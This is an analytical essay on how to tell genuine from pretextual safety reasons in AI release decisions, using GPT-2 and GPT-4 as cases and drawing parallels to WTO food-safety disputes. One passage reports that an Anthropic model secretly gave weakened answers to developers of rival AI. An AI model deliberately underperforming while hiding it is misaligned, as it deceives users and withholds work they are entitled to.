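# Telling genuine safety reasons from pretextual ones in AI release decisions

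## What a pretextual safety reason is, and why it is hard to detect

AI companies often cite safety as their reason for withholding a model, limiting who may use it, or releasing it with safeguards. Critics often suspect another motive, such as publicity or a shortage of computing power. In law, a pretext is a stated reason that was not the real one. Courts and trade tribunals have spent decades looking for pretexts in the decisions of governments and employers.

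An early public dispute of this kind in AI concerned GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that predicts the next word of a text and can therefore write whole passages. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI declined to publish the full model, its training code or its dataset because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller version instead, called the decision an experiment, and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

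OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, starting with 124 million parameters in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The full model came out on November 5, and Synced reported it the same day in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

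OpenAI published what it had learned when it released the final model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, so the last increase in size added little credibility. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse without writing any code for it. They attributed even the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement.

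Many researchers thought the model had been withheld to attract press coverage. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the affair a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia argued that withholding the model would hurt poorly funded academics while doing little to stop malicious users from copying it. In a review of 2019, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote that many machine-learning researchers saw the affair as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly approved.

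### Pretext and mixed motives

A release decision is a developer's choice to publish, sell, restrict, delay or cancel an AI model. Developers have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, as one of several methods. The developer releases a system gradually and, between stages, watches for misuse and studies possible harms.

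A stated reason for a decision is a pretext when it was not the real reason. Motives are mixed when the stated reason was real but the company also had others. OpenAI provided an unusually clear example of mixed motives in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 but withheld the model's size, its training data and the methods behind it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say how much each reason mattered.

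Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, once models grew more capable. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes another interview from that week, in which he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Mollman also raised the possibility, which OpenAI had not mentioned, that some of the training data might be under copyright and that secrecy about it could limit the company's legal liability.

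If OpenAI had cited only safety, it would have given a reason that its chief scientist did hold, at least for the future, but readers would still have misunderstood what drove the decision. Executives rarely rank their motives in public as Sutskever did, so outsiders usually have, at best, an unranked list of reasons.

GPT-2 may have been a mixed case too. In a February 2019 post that Zeus News reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton saw some truth on both sides. He found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were alarmed, because they talked so often about AI in the wrong hands. He also thought the company had a record of using its blog to push immature work into the news.

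### Two questions about one reason

Arguments about pretext tend to conflate whether evidence supports the stated reason with whether that reason moved the people who decided. A support test assesses the first, whatever the decider had in mind, and a sincerity test assesses the second. A reason can pass one test and fail the other, as four invented cases show.

| | The reason moved the directors | The reason did not move the directors |
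|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supports it** | Tests show that a model can break into bank networks. The directors read the results and hold the model back. | The directors hold a model back because they lack the computers to run it, and announce a hacking risk. Test results that none of them had read show that the risk is real. |
| **Evidence does not support it** | The directors are afraid that a model will help people make poisons. No test bears this out, and they hold it back anyway. | The directors want headlines, so they announce a danger that nobody has looked for. |

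Only the right-hand column contains pretexts. The directors who fear poisons have made a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but they gave their real reason. The directors who lacked computers misled everyone about theirs, though their decision may still make the public safer. The support test is useful for deciding whether to be afraid of the model, while the sincerity test is useful for deciding how far to trust the company's next announcement.

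OpenAI's safety reason for withholding GPT-2 was poorly supported at the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Lipton had trained a program to fabricate product reviews in 2015 and accepted that such technology carried some risk. He was puzzled by the idea that holding back this one model would help, since he expected dozens of other laboratories to be capable of the same result within a month or two. OpenAI had conceded that others could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion.

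Hindsight is of limited help in detecting a pretext. The Decoder, comparing GPT-2 with the models of 2026, noted that the feared harms never materialized. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later compared the GPT-2 decision to a trader's problem, in which one can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when (excerpted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). A fair support test would in any case depend on what the evidence justified in February 2019.

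It is even harder to tell whether a stated reason is sincere. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019), Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, described the theory that OpenAI wanted publicity. On this view, the company knew that reporters like stories about dangerous AI, and as a nonprofit it stood to gain donations from the coverage. Lowe addressed the question of how anyone could know that this was not the main motive, writing, "The short answer is: we don't." He believed OpenAI himself because he had interned there and knew many of the people. That is decent evidence, but people who don't know OpenAI's staff can't use it.

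The public record on GPT-2 contains evidence for both a genuine safety reason and a pretextual one. Nearly a year before the announcement, OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, and such an early prediction is hard to dismiss as an excuse. However, the company had also given journalists access to GPT-2, and the major stories appeared at about the same time as its own blog post. This may suggest that it wanted publicity, but a laboratory that was truly alarmed might also have contacted the press.

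OpenAI's explanation also changed over the nine months. The February announcement did not mention stages. It promised a further public discussion in six months, and the stages first appeared in an update in May. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case. So the last stretch of delay served more to set a precedent than to prevent misuse. These changes are consistent with an organization learning as it went, but also with one revising its story to make it look more consistent.

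AI makes pretextual safety reasons harder to detect in two ways. First, a warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is, so a company may issue the same warning out of fear or to boast. Second, withholding a model removes the best evidence for the support test, because outsiders cannot examine the model. Outsiders soon rebuilt GPT-2, and one of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying. Models that cost far more to train will take longer to copy independently.

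### What else might explain the decision

To suspect a pretext is to have some other motive in mind. For withholding a model, the candidates are these:

- **Scarce computing power.** A company may be unable to serve a model to everyone who would pay for it. This question hangs over Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026, citing its hacking ability, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts.
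- **Publicity.** Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees a single routine running from GPT-2 to Anthropic's models, "scare, hype, release", and points out that several signatories of the 2019 announcement now work at Anthropic. They do, though sincere people would also carry a worry from one employer to the next.
- **Keeping rivals out.** When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to people building advanced AI, without telling them. After protests Anthropic made the limit visible and kept it. The newsletter The Batch, in *Behold Mythos!*, objected that it still hampered developers whose technology might compete with Anthropic's.
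- **Legal exposure.** Copyright was the example with GPT-4. A company might equally fear lawsuits over what users do with a model.

Companies also give safety reasons for releasing models, usually by claiming that the safeguards are good enough. Sutskever defended the launch of GPT-4 by citing its guardrails and OpenAI's monitoring of users. The most obvious rival motive for a release is revenue. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a developer earns back a significant fraction of a leading model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that window. Even when little money is at stake, a company has a competitive motive to release, since it may lose users to a rival that doesn't wait. A coming share offering can push in either direction, because investors like sales but may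 also be attracted by news of a model too powerful to sell.

### Costly signals

If a company can easily claim a safety reason it doesn't hold, one can look at what the company gave up. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a CSET brief, applies the idea of costly signals from international relations to AI. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who did not mean the claim would lose a lot by performing the act. The brief's own definition is based on what the sender would lose, in money, reputation or political standing, by failing to carry out a promise or threat.

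They distinguish four kinds. A sender *ties its hands* by making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model. *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as when a company builds a large testing facility. *Installment costs* fall later, such as years of continuing verification. *Reducible costs* also fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does next. One example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

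The brief treats Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model as an installment cost because Anthropic waited until another company had released something similar, which showed that it was willing to avoid a rush. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has since said that Anthropic had Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that holding it back lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. If he is right about that loss, the delay is good evidence of sincerity. But the estimate comes from the person whose sincerity is in question, and nobody can know what Claude would have earned if Anthropic had released it in 2022.

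A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere actor would not make it too. An insincere actor will make it when being believed is worth more to them than what they give up. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, for states that want to reassure their rivals about powerful AI. They argue that an aggressive state with enough to gain can feign restraint, accept the losses, and break its word once it has the advantage. They add that intentions change as officials leave or come to want different things. Both points also apply to companies, so a sacrifice made in 2022 is evidence about the people who ran the company then, and not necessarily about its current leaders or what they want now.

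The relevant cost is also the net cost. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it saves the computing power those sales would have used and may gain free publicity. If it could not have served the customers anyway, it gives up very little. This is relevant to what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability, which is how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

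Withholding a model when doing so is costly is evidence that a company's safety fear is real, but does not prove it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with a real fear would withhold a model 90% of the time, and a company without one would do so 30% of the time because it lacks computers. Seeing the model withheld then triples the odds that the fear is real. An observer who started at even odds should move to three to one, which leaves a 25% chance that the safety reason is a pretext.

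### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who judges a safety reason can make two errors. One is to believe a false reason. If the company used that reason to withhold a model, customers and researchers go without something useful, rivals may lose ground unfairly, and the company gains trust that it will use to support its next claim. If the company instead released a model by citing safeguards it doesn't believe in, the result is whatever harm the model does.

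The other error is to ridicule or penalize a company for giving a genuine reason, which teaches other companies to keep quiet about risks. Lowe saw signs of this in 2019. One researcher had remarked that DeepMind, a rival laboratory, could have made a similar fuss over WaveNet, its program for generating realistic speech, and had been more responsible for not doing so. But DeepMind's initial release had not discussed the ethical implications. If companies get more credit for silence than for a warning, they have little reason to warn anybody. A company with a sincere reason to hold a model back may also give in to the criticism and release it.

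No standard of proof eliminates both errors. A judge who demands strong evidence before calling a reason false will accept more false reasons, while one who acts on thin suspicion will wrongly reject more honest companies' reasons. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses, so assigning that burden also determines which error is more common.

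## The beef hormones dispute: is there a risk assessment behind the ban?

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules among governments and hears their disputes, can make the same two errors when it judges one government's ban on another's food. It can accept a false health reason, which shields farmers in the importing country from competition at everyone else's expense, or reject a genuine one, which may let people eat something harmful. To avoid these errors, it relies mainly on a support test. A government that restricts food on health grounds must have a scientific assessment of the danger, and WTO judges ask whether that assessment supports the restriction. The first case to test this rule concerned a European ban on beef from cattle given growth hormones, and it became one of the longest disputes in the trading system.

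### Why the treaty requires science

Governments could restrict imports for health reasons long before the WTO existed. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from 1948, had an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The exception was loose, but according to Sandford's *Hormonal Imbalance* (1999), this mattered little for decades because most governments already kept out foreign food openly, through quotas and special exemptions, and did not need a health excuse.

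The Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1994, cut back this open protection. Negotiators expected some governments to use health rules to restore it. The WTO describes an unneeded health restriction as "a particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge" because it is so technical (reproduced in Weiler and Cho, 2006, *The Law of Regional Economic Integration in the American Hemisphere*). Claims about the dangers of an AI model are at least as technical.

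The negotiators responded with the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)*, a treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. In plain words, the provisions on science are these:

- **Article 2.2.** A government may restrict trade only as far as protecting health requires. It must follow scientific principles, and it may not keep a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 allows.
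- **Article 5.1.** A government must base its restriction on a risk assessment that suits the circumstances. For substances in food, this means evaluating their potential to harm human or animal health.
- **Article 5.7.** Where the evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt a provisional measure on the information it has. It must then look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

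The treaty lets each government choose how much protection it wants, but it is less clear about whether governments may consider public fear. According to Sandford, an early draft would have let them consider "genuine consumer concerns", though the phrase was in square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on it. The final treaty drops the phrase without stating that such concerns are irrelevant. The hormones dispute was already under way, and he thinks it influenced the European position in the negotiations.

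### From a veal scandal to a settlement

European consumers turned against growth hormones in the 1970s, after evidence emerged that illegal use in veal production had caused hormonal irregularities in some adolescents. In 1980 ministers of the European Communities (EC), now the European Union, promised a ban to restore confidence in beef. A 1981 directive banned hormones in general but let member states keep permitting five of them for growth while scientists examined the effects. Sandford recounts that surveys for the European Commission found little risk from residues in food. The EC still extended the ban to those five in 1988.

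The ban now covered three natural hormones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). It applied to European farmers as well as imports. The United States used an older trade agreement to request that a group of technical experts examine the science, but the EC resisted, arguing that the agreement barely applied to rules about production methods. In 1989 the United States raised duties on some European goods.

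The United States and Canada brought the dispute to the WTO in 1996, and a three-person panel ruled against the EC in August 1997. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, gave its decision the following January. That decision, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), overturned much of the panel's reasoning but upheld its central finding that the EC had no risk assessment supporting the ban.

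Both sides claimed victory. The EC wanted about four years to complete new risk assessments and change its law, while the United States and Canada would allow only ten months. An arbitrator set a deadline of 15 months. When the EC missed it, WTO arbitrators in July 1999 authorized the United States to retaliate against up to $116.8 million of trade a year, and Canada against up to 11.3 million Canadian dollars.

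Meanwhile the European Commission had paid for 17 studies of hormone residues in meat, carried out between 1998 and 2001. According to *Continued suspense* (Hoekman and Trachtman, 2010), an EC scientific committee issued an opinion in 1999 and revised it in 2000 and 2002. Relying on this work, the EC adopted a new directive in 2003 that banned oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five hormones provisionally. It then argued that it had complied and that the retaliation should end.

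In October 2008, the Appellate Body's *Continued Suspension* report set aside the panel's findings against the new ban, but did not find the ban lawful either. According to InforMEA's database summary of the case, *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008), the EC had not shown that the continued retaliation was illegal, because it had not established that it had removed the original violation. In a 2009 settlement, the EC kept the ban but opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States scaled back its duties. Canada made a similar deal in 2011.

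### General hazards and specific risks

The EC's best-known evidence in 1998 was a set of monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that the hormones carried a general risk of cancer. The WTO Appellate Body accepted this but found the monographs insufficient because they did not evaluate people's exposure to hormone residues from eating the meat of treated animals. Most scientists who had studied the residues concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

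Hoekman and Trachtman point out that all scientific work involves extrapolation, so requiring a risk assessment to be specific means judging how much extrapolation to allow. In 2008 the Appellate Body kept the requirement but clarified that the EC had to show that residues could cause harm, not that they would.

An AI developer might likewise withhold a model and cite research showing that language models can help people find flaws in software. Like the cancer monographs, that research would be too general. A specific assessment would test the withheld model, with the tools and safeguards customers would have, on the kinds of systems it might attack.

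The EC's more promising argument was that farmers might give cattle too much hormone and inspectors might fail to notice. The panel had refused to treat this as part of a risk assessment. The WTO Appellate Body called the refusal a legal error, because an assessment should cover "the actual potential for adverse effects on human health in the real world". The EC lost on the point anyway, because it had raised the possibility of abuse without evaluating it. One paper from a 1995 conference offered a framework for analyzing such problems, but its author had not investigated what was happening at European borders or in the exporting countries.

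This part of the ruling applies well to AI, where many of the dangers developers cite come from misuse. A developer could include misuse in its risk assessment, but it would have to examine who might misuse the model, how, and whether its safeguards would stop them.

There was almost no evidence on MGA. The United States and Canada knew of studies but declined to submit them, saying they were proprietary and confidential. This secrecy did not hurt the complainants' case, because the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the EC had no risk assessment for MGA. A complainant must present an initial case before the defending government has to answer, but Sandford notes that this is often easy, since it may be enough that nobody can point to an assessment. An AI developer that kept its tests secret would be in a worse position than the complainants were, because its own reason would lack support.

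### What it means to base a ban on an assessment

The panel had required evidence that European officials "actually took into account" a risk assessment when they adopted the ban or decided to keep it, and it observed that the directives' preambles mentioned no studies. This requirement would have partly tested sincerity, because a government that had never looked at an assessment would have failed, even though one that had taken an assessment into account could still have acted for some other reason.

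The WTO Appellate Body rejected the requirement. It read "based on" as an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which anyone can observe without knowing what officials were thinking. The results of the assessment must reasonably support the measure, which the Appellate Body called a rational relationship. It added that a government may rely on an assessment by another government or an international organization.

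Article 5.1 is therefore a support test. The invented directors described earlier would pass it. They hold back a model because they lack computers, but test results that none of them has read show a real hacking risk.

There are good reasons for such a rule. The Appellate Body worried that requiring proof of reliance would exclude sound evidence, especially for restrictions older than the treaty. A ban that prevents cancer also does so regardless of what evidence regulators had read. But the rule lets a government gather its evidence after the decision. The 17 studies began ten years after the 1988 directive, and the EC had told the arbitrator that it was entitled to support the existing ban with a proper assessment. Weiler and Cho point their students to this sequence when they ask why the Appellate Body overruled the panel.

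The panel's approach also has some merit. Prévost, in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization’s Agreement on the Application*, quotes the legal scholar J. Peel, who thought that requiring regulators to take an assessment into account and respond to it could force them to state their objectives and explain their choices. A company that had to do the same before announcing a release decision would leave a record that others could check, and would find it harder to assemble its reasons afterwards.

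### Zero risk and minority opinions

The requirement of a rational relationship still allows a government to be very cautious. Dr. Lucier, one of the panel's scientific advisers, estimated the risk from added oestrogen at between zero and one in a million. The panel dismissed this as a statistical range and "not a scientifically identified risk". The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, finding that the treaty sets no minimum size of risk. A government may aim for zero risk, as the EC did, even where an international standard accepts more.

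A government may refuse to tolerate even a one-in-a-million danger, but it must show that the danger exists. Scientists can never be absolutely certain that a substance will not harm anyone, and the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this theoretical uncertainty does not count as a risk.

A government also does not have to follow the majority of scientists. It may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", and the Appellate Body was more willing to accept this when the danger is life-threatening and imminent. But the Appellate Body also considered what the dissenter had studied. Dr. Lucier's estimate did not come from his own research on residues in meat from treated cattle, so it could not outweigh the studies of those residues. By this standard, an eminent researcher's general alarm about AI would do little to justify withholding a particular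 model, but a problem that a lone evaluator found by testing that model might be enough, even if her colleagues had missed it.

### How far judges may second-guess scientists

In 1998 the EC wanted panels to defer to any reasonable scientific judgment by a government. The WTO Appellate Body rejected both this approach and the opposite one, in which a panel starts afresh and reaches its own view. It required panels to make an "objective assessment of the facts".

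That formula gave panels wide discretion. The panel had misread Dr. Lucier's estimate as covering all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the small fraction added for growth. The Appellate Body acknowledged the mistake but let the panel's assessment stand, because the error was neither deliberate nor so grossly negligent as to amount to bad faith.

Ten years later, the Appellate Body reversed the second panel's finding against the permanent ban, citing "numerous flaws" in the panel's analysis. The panel had started with its own experts' opinions and then checked whether the EC's assessment agreed with them. According to Hoekman and Trachtman, the Appellate Body held that a panel may not decide whether a government's assessment is correct, only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it and whether the results sufficiently justify the measure.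 The Appellate Body declined to apply this test itself, so nobody knows whether the 17 studies would have passed.

Prévost describes a more precise rule that came out of a later dispute over Australia's restrictions on apple imports. A panel checks the underlying science only for legitimacy by the standards of the relevant scientific community. It examines the reasoning more closely, to see whether that science sufficiently supports the conclusions.

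Outside reviewers of an AI company could divide their work in the same way. They would accept any test that competent evaluators regard as sound, and concentrate on whether the results justify what the company did. For example, a score on a hacking test might be reliable and still give no reason to withhold the model from hospitals. But reviewers would have less of a shared standard than toxicologists, who have had decades to agree on methods, because testing AI models for dangerous abilities is a much younger field.

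### Scientific evidence as a stand-in for intent

The treaty's rules don't depend on what officials were thinking, but Hoekman and Trachtman argue that the demand for science is an indirect way of finding out intent. WTO judges say that they do not search for subjective motives, and direct evidence of protectionism is rare. But a government that is addressing a real health problem should be able to produce some scientific basis for its concern. If it can't, and its rule also hurts foreign producers, a wish to protect domestic producers becomes a plausible explanation, though Hoekman and Trachtman accept that it is not the only one.

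The hormones ban is an awkward case for this argument because it failed the scientific test even though the judges did not consider it protectionist. In a separate ruling under Article 5.5, which covers inconsistent levels of protection, the WTO Appellate Body declined to infer that the EC had meant to shield its beef producers, and pointed to the depth of public anxiety about hormones.

The EC's willingness to endure a decade of retaliation is weak evidence that it meant what it said. The duties covered European beef, but most of the burden fell on exporters of other goods rather than on beef farmers, the people most likely to want trade protection.

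The test could also make the opposite error and accept a pretextual measure. Suppose a government that wants to help its poultry farmers finds a respected toxicologist who has studied some residue in imported chicken and disagrees with most of her colleagues. It commissions an assessment that reports her view fairly, then announces that it will accept no risk at all. This government has a good chance of satisfying Article 5.1 even if no minister cares about the residue. Hoekman and Trachtman themselves call the test weak, because a minority view is enough and governments may choose any level of protection.

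A scientific basis is stronger evidence of a government's sincerity when an insincere government would find it hard to obtain one. AI companies may be able to obtain one quite easily, because developers usually design or choose their own tests, and a capable model is likely to do something alarming in at least one of them. The absence of any supporting test would be more informative, since a company that was truly worried would be expected to look for evidence. But a company might also have no such test because it was frightened and acted in a hurry.

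### Article 5.7 and the company that "cannot rule out" a danger

Suppose a company restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Taken literally, the phrase describes the theoretical uncertainty that the Appellate Body refused to count as a risk. If the company means more than that, it could present the restriction as a provisional measure.

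In 1998 the EC relied on a general principle of precaution rather than on Article 5.7. The WTO Appellate Body held that such a principle does not override the duty to have a risk assessment. In Sandford's reading, the EC accepted that the science was sufficient and "just didn't trust it". By 2003 the EC had invoked Article 5.7 for five of the hormones. That article sets four conditions.

*The scientific evidence must be insufficient.* The second panel thought that the existence of international standards for the hormones showed that the evidence had been sufficient, and that only a "critical mass" of new findings could change that. Hoekman and Trachtman report that the Appellate Body disagreed and required only that new scientific developments call into question whether the existing evidence still allowed an objective assessment. A government that wants more protection than the standard provides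 may also need research that nobody has done. The company, similarly, must name the question that its tests leave open. For example, it may know that the model answers textbook questions about viruses but not whether the model helps a novice in a laboratory. If good trials have already shown that novices gain nothing, the company can't call the evidence insufficient just because it dislikes the result.

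*The measure must rest on available pertinent information.* Under the treaty, this includes information from international organizations and from other governments' measures, and the EC offered its committee's opinions and the studies behind them. Ignorance alone would therefore not be enough for the company, which would need some positive sign of danger, such as a worrying partial result or a specialist's account of what the model had helped her do. A rival's restriction on a similar model might count as some evidence, but it would add nothing if the rival were only citing the company's own restriction.

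*The government must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment.* A company would have to run or commission the missing trial, and perhaps give outside researchers access to the model. If it restricted the model and then stopped testing, the restriction would no longer be justified, even if the original fear was reasonable. This condition is the most useful of the four for judging motive, because a company that is using uncertainty as an excuse has little reason to reduce it.

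*The government must review the measure within a reasonable time.* Article 5.7 sets no deadline, and the EC's provisional ban was five years old when the Appellate Body ruled. Developers replace their models far faster than that, so a reasonable period for a company would probably be months. The company should set a review date and state in advance what result would lead it to lift the restriction. OpenAI did the first of these with GPT-2, when it promised a further public discussion in six months.

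The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding on the first condition without deciding whether the provisional ban was lawful, so the hormones dispute offers little guidance on how strictly judges would apply the other three. The same conditions could apply to a company that releases a model with extra safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger. The safeguards would be the provisional measure, and the company would have to keep checking whether they were still needed and still strong enough.

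### Too weak or too strict?

Sandford thinks the 1998 ruling made the test too weak. He prefers the panel's two steps, in which scientists establish whether there is a risk and politicians then decide how much protection to provide. The Appellate Body blurred these steps, and he fears that subjective considerations will enter the assessment. He objects to bans that placate consumers while claiming to protect their health, which he considers disguised restrictions just as much as protectionist bans are. He suggests labeling the product instead, so that worried buyers can avoid it. He does not object to dissenting science, because substances such as asbestos and thalidomide seemed safe before their harms became known.

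Prévost makes the opposite complaint, that a rule intended to filter out protectionists also blocks governments responding honestly to their citizens. Regulators often respond to public fear of a new technology with no hidden wish to protect domestic industry, but the case law lets them act on that fear only after scientists have established a risk.

Both describe sincere public fear with little science behind it, but they disagree about whether the fear is a legitimate reason. Whether the health reason was a pretext depends a good deal on who was afraid. If European ministers shared the public's fear of cancer, they gave their real reason. But if they believed their own scientific surveys and only wanted people to buy beef again, the health reason was a pretext, even though no one was trying to keep out American meat. A support test would treat these two cases identically. A company could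 likewise give a pretext by announcing that a model is dangerous when it really fears public outrage.

### Enforcement without an Appellate Body

The hormones ban stayed in place even when the WTO's Appellate Body was working. WTO rulings have force because governments value the system and because the winning side can get permission to retaliate. Both reasons apply only if a dispute reaches a binding decision.

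That is now much harder. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017, accusing it of exceeding its powers. In 2019 membership fell below the three people needed to hear an appeal, and by October 2023, when Prévost described the situation, there were no members left. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void", which means that nobody can hear the appeal and the panel's report never becomes binding. Since 2020, some WTO members, including the European Union and Canada, have agreed to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them. If the United States brought the hormones case again now, a panel could still examine the science, but the European Union could block its ruling by appealing.

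## Australian salmon and British poultry: inconsistency and timing as evidence

A government may be able to satisfy a scientific test with a study commissioned for the purpose, so judges also look at how the government behaves. If it bans one product because of a disease but admits another that carries the same disease, or introduces a health rule just as its farmers are asking for protection, its stated reason becomes harder to believe. Such conduct helped decide two cases. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, and in 1982 the European Court of Justice ruled against British rules that had kept French turkeys out of Britain at Christmas.

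### A ban on salmon but not on bait

Australia admitted salmon products freely until 1975, when it prohibited them unless exporters had treated them in a way likely to prevent disease. In practice, this kept out uncooked salmon but allowed heat-treated salmon. The ban was meant to protect fish rather than people. According to the WTO panel report *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998), none of the diseases at issue was a concern for human health.

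Australia had no commercial salmon farms in 1975, and the ban mainly protected trout caught for sport. Tasmanian farmers produced the first commercial salmon in 1986–87, and output grew from about 20 tons that year to about 6,200 tons in 1994–95. So the ban can't have begun as a favor to existing salmon farmers, though it may have become one. A reason can be genuine when a government adopts a rule and a pretext when it later keeps the rule.

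When Canada asked to sell uncooked salmon in Australia, Australian quarantine officials studied Canada's wild-caught Pacific salmon. In a draft of May 1995, they recommended admitting it under certain conditions. Canada began its WTO complaint that October. In the final version of December 1996, the officials recommended keeping the ban, and the Director of Quarantine agreed.

The WTO Appellate Body found that the final version was not a proper risk assessment, because the officials had described what might happen without adequately evaluating how likely it was. Canada also complained that Australia was inconsistent. Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement prohibits some inconsistencies, and a complainant must establish three elements:

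1. The government aims for different levels of protection in comparable situations.
2. The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. The differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

David Victor points out in *Risk Management and the World Trading System* that this is the only provision in the treaty that specifically limits how much protection a government may choose, and that applying it means comparing the country's own policies with each other. A government may be as cautious as it likes if it is about equally cautious toward similar dangers. By the same logic, an AI company that withholds a model is not inconsistent merely because a rival has released a similar one, since the rival may accept more risk. It is better to compare the model with others from the same company.

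The panel compared salmon with four groups of fish that Australia let in: two groups of sea fish and eels for eating, whole frozen herring for use as bait, and live ornamental fish. Australia objected that situations were comparable only if both the diseases and the consequences of an outbreak were similar. The Appellate Body held that either similarity was enough, and that one shared disease sufficed even if salmon might carry many others. American employment courts also have to decide how similar two cases must be when they compare a worker with colleagues. A loose test of comparability does little harm under Article 5.5, because the government can still justify the difference under the second element.

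Australia described its policy on salmon as "very conservative", but it often let in bait herring and ornamental fish without any controls. The evidence before the panel indicated that both were at least as risky as the salmon. This is not surprising, since anglers put bait straight into the water and people keep ornamental fish alive, whereas a salmon fillet usually goes to a kitchen.

A comparator can also help show whether the danger is real. Wooldridge, one of the panel's scientific advisers, suggested that a product might not need a full risk assessment if a country had imported it regularly for many years, with the same disease agent in it, and detected no harm. A company worried about a new model could similarly check what happened after it released an older model with the same ability.

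### Adding up weak signs

The third element of Article 5.5 comes closest to a finding of pretext. The panel relied on six signs, which it divided into "warning signals" and additional factors, and the Appellate Body reviewed each one.

| Sign | What the panel relied on | What the Appellate Body decided |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signal 1 | Australia's different treatment of salmon was arbitrary. | Accepted it as a warning, not as proof |
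| Warning signal 2 | The difference was large: a ban for salmon, and tolerance for bait and ornamental fish. | Accepted it as a separate sign |
| Warning signal 3 | Australia had no proper risk assessment for the ban. | Accepted it and called it "a strong indication" |
| Additional factor 1 | Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish. | Rejected it as a repeat of the first warning |
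| Additional factor 2 | Officials reversed their draft recommendation without explaining why. | Accepted it, though not as proof by itself |
| Additional factor 3 | Australia seemed not to control the movement of salmon inside the country. | Accepted it but gave it little weight |

The reversal between the draft and final reports attracted the most argument. The panel thought it "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect salmon farmers. Australia replied that no treaty obliges a government to follow its drafts, and accused the panel of speculating about lobbying. The Appellate Body answered that the panel had never said there was such an obligation, and had correctly treated the draft as part of the process that led to the final report.

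A government afraid of fish diseases should also worry about salmon moving within the country. The panel had doubts about Australia's internal controls on such movement but made no finding, so this evidence counted for little.

The Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion that the signs, taken together, showed a disguised restriction on trade. Weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose each sign is twice as likely to appear when a reason is a pretext as when it is genuine. Three independent signs would raise even odds of pretext to eight to one, or about 89%. If two of the three describe the same fact, the odds would rise only to four to one, or 80%.

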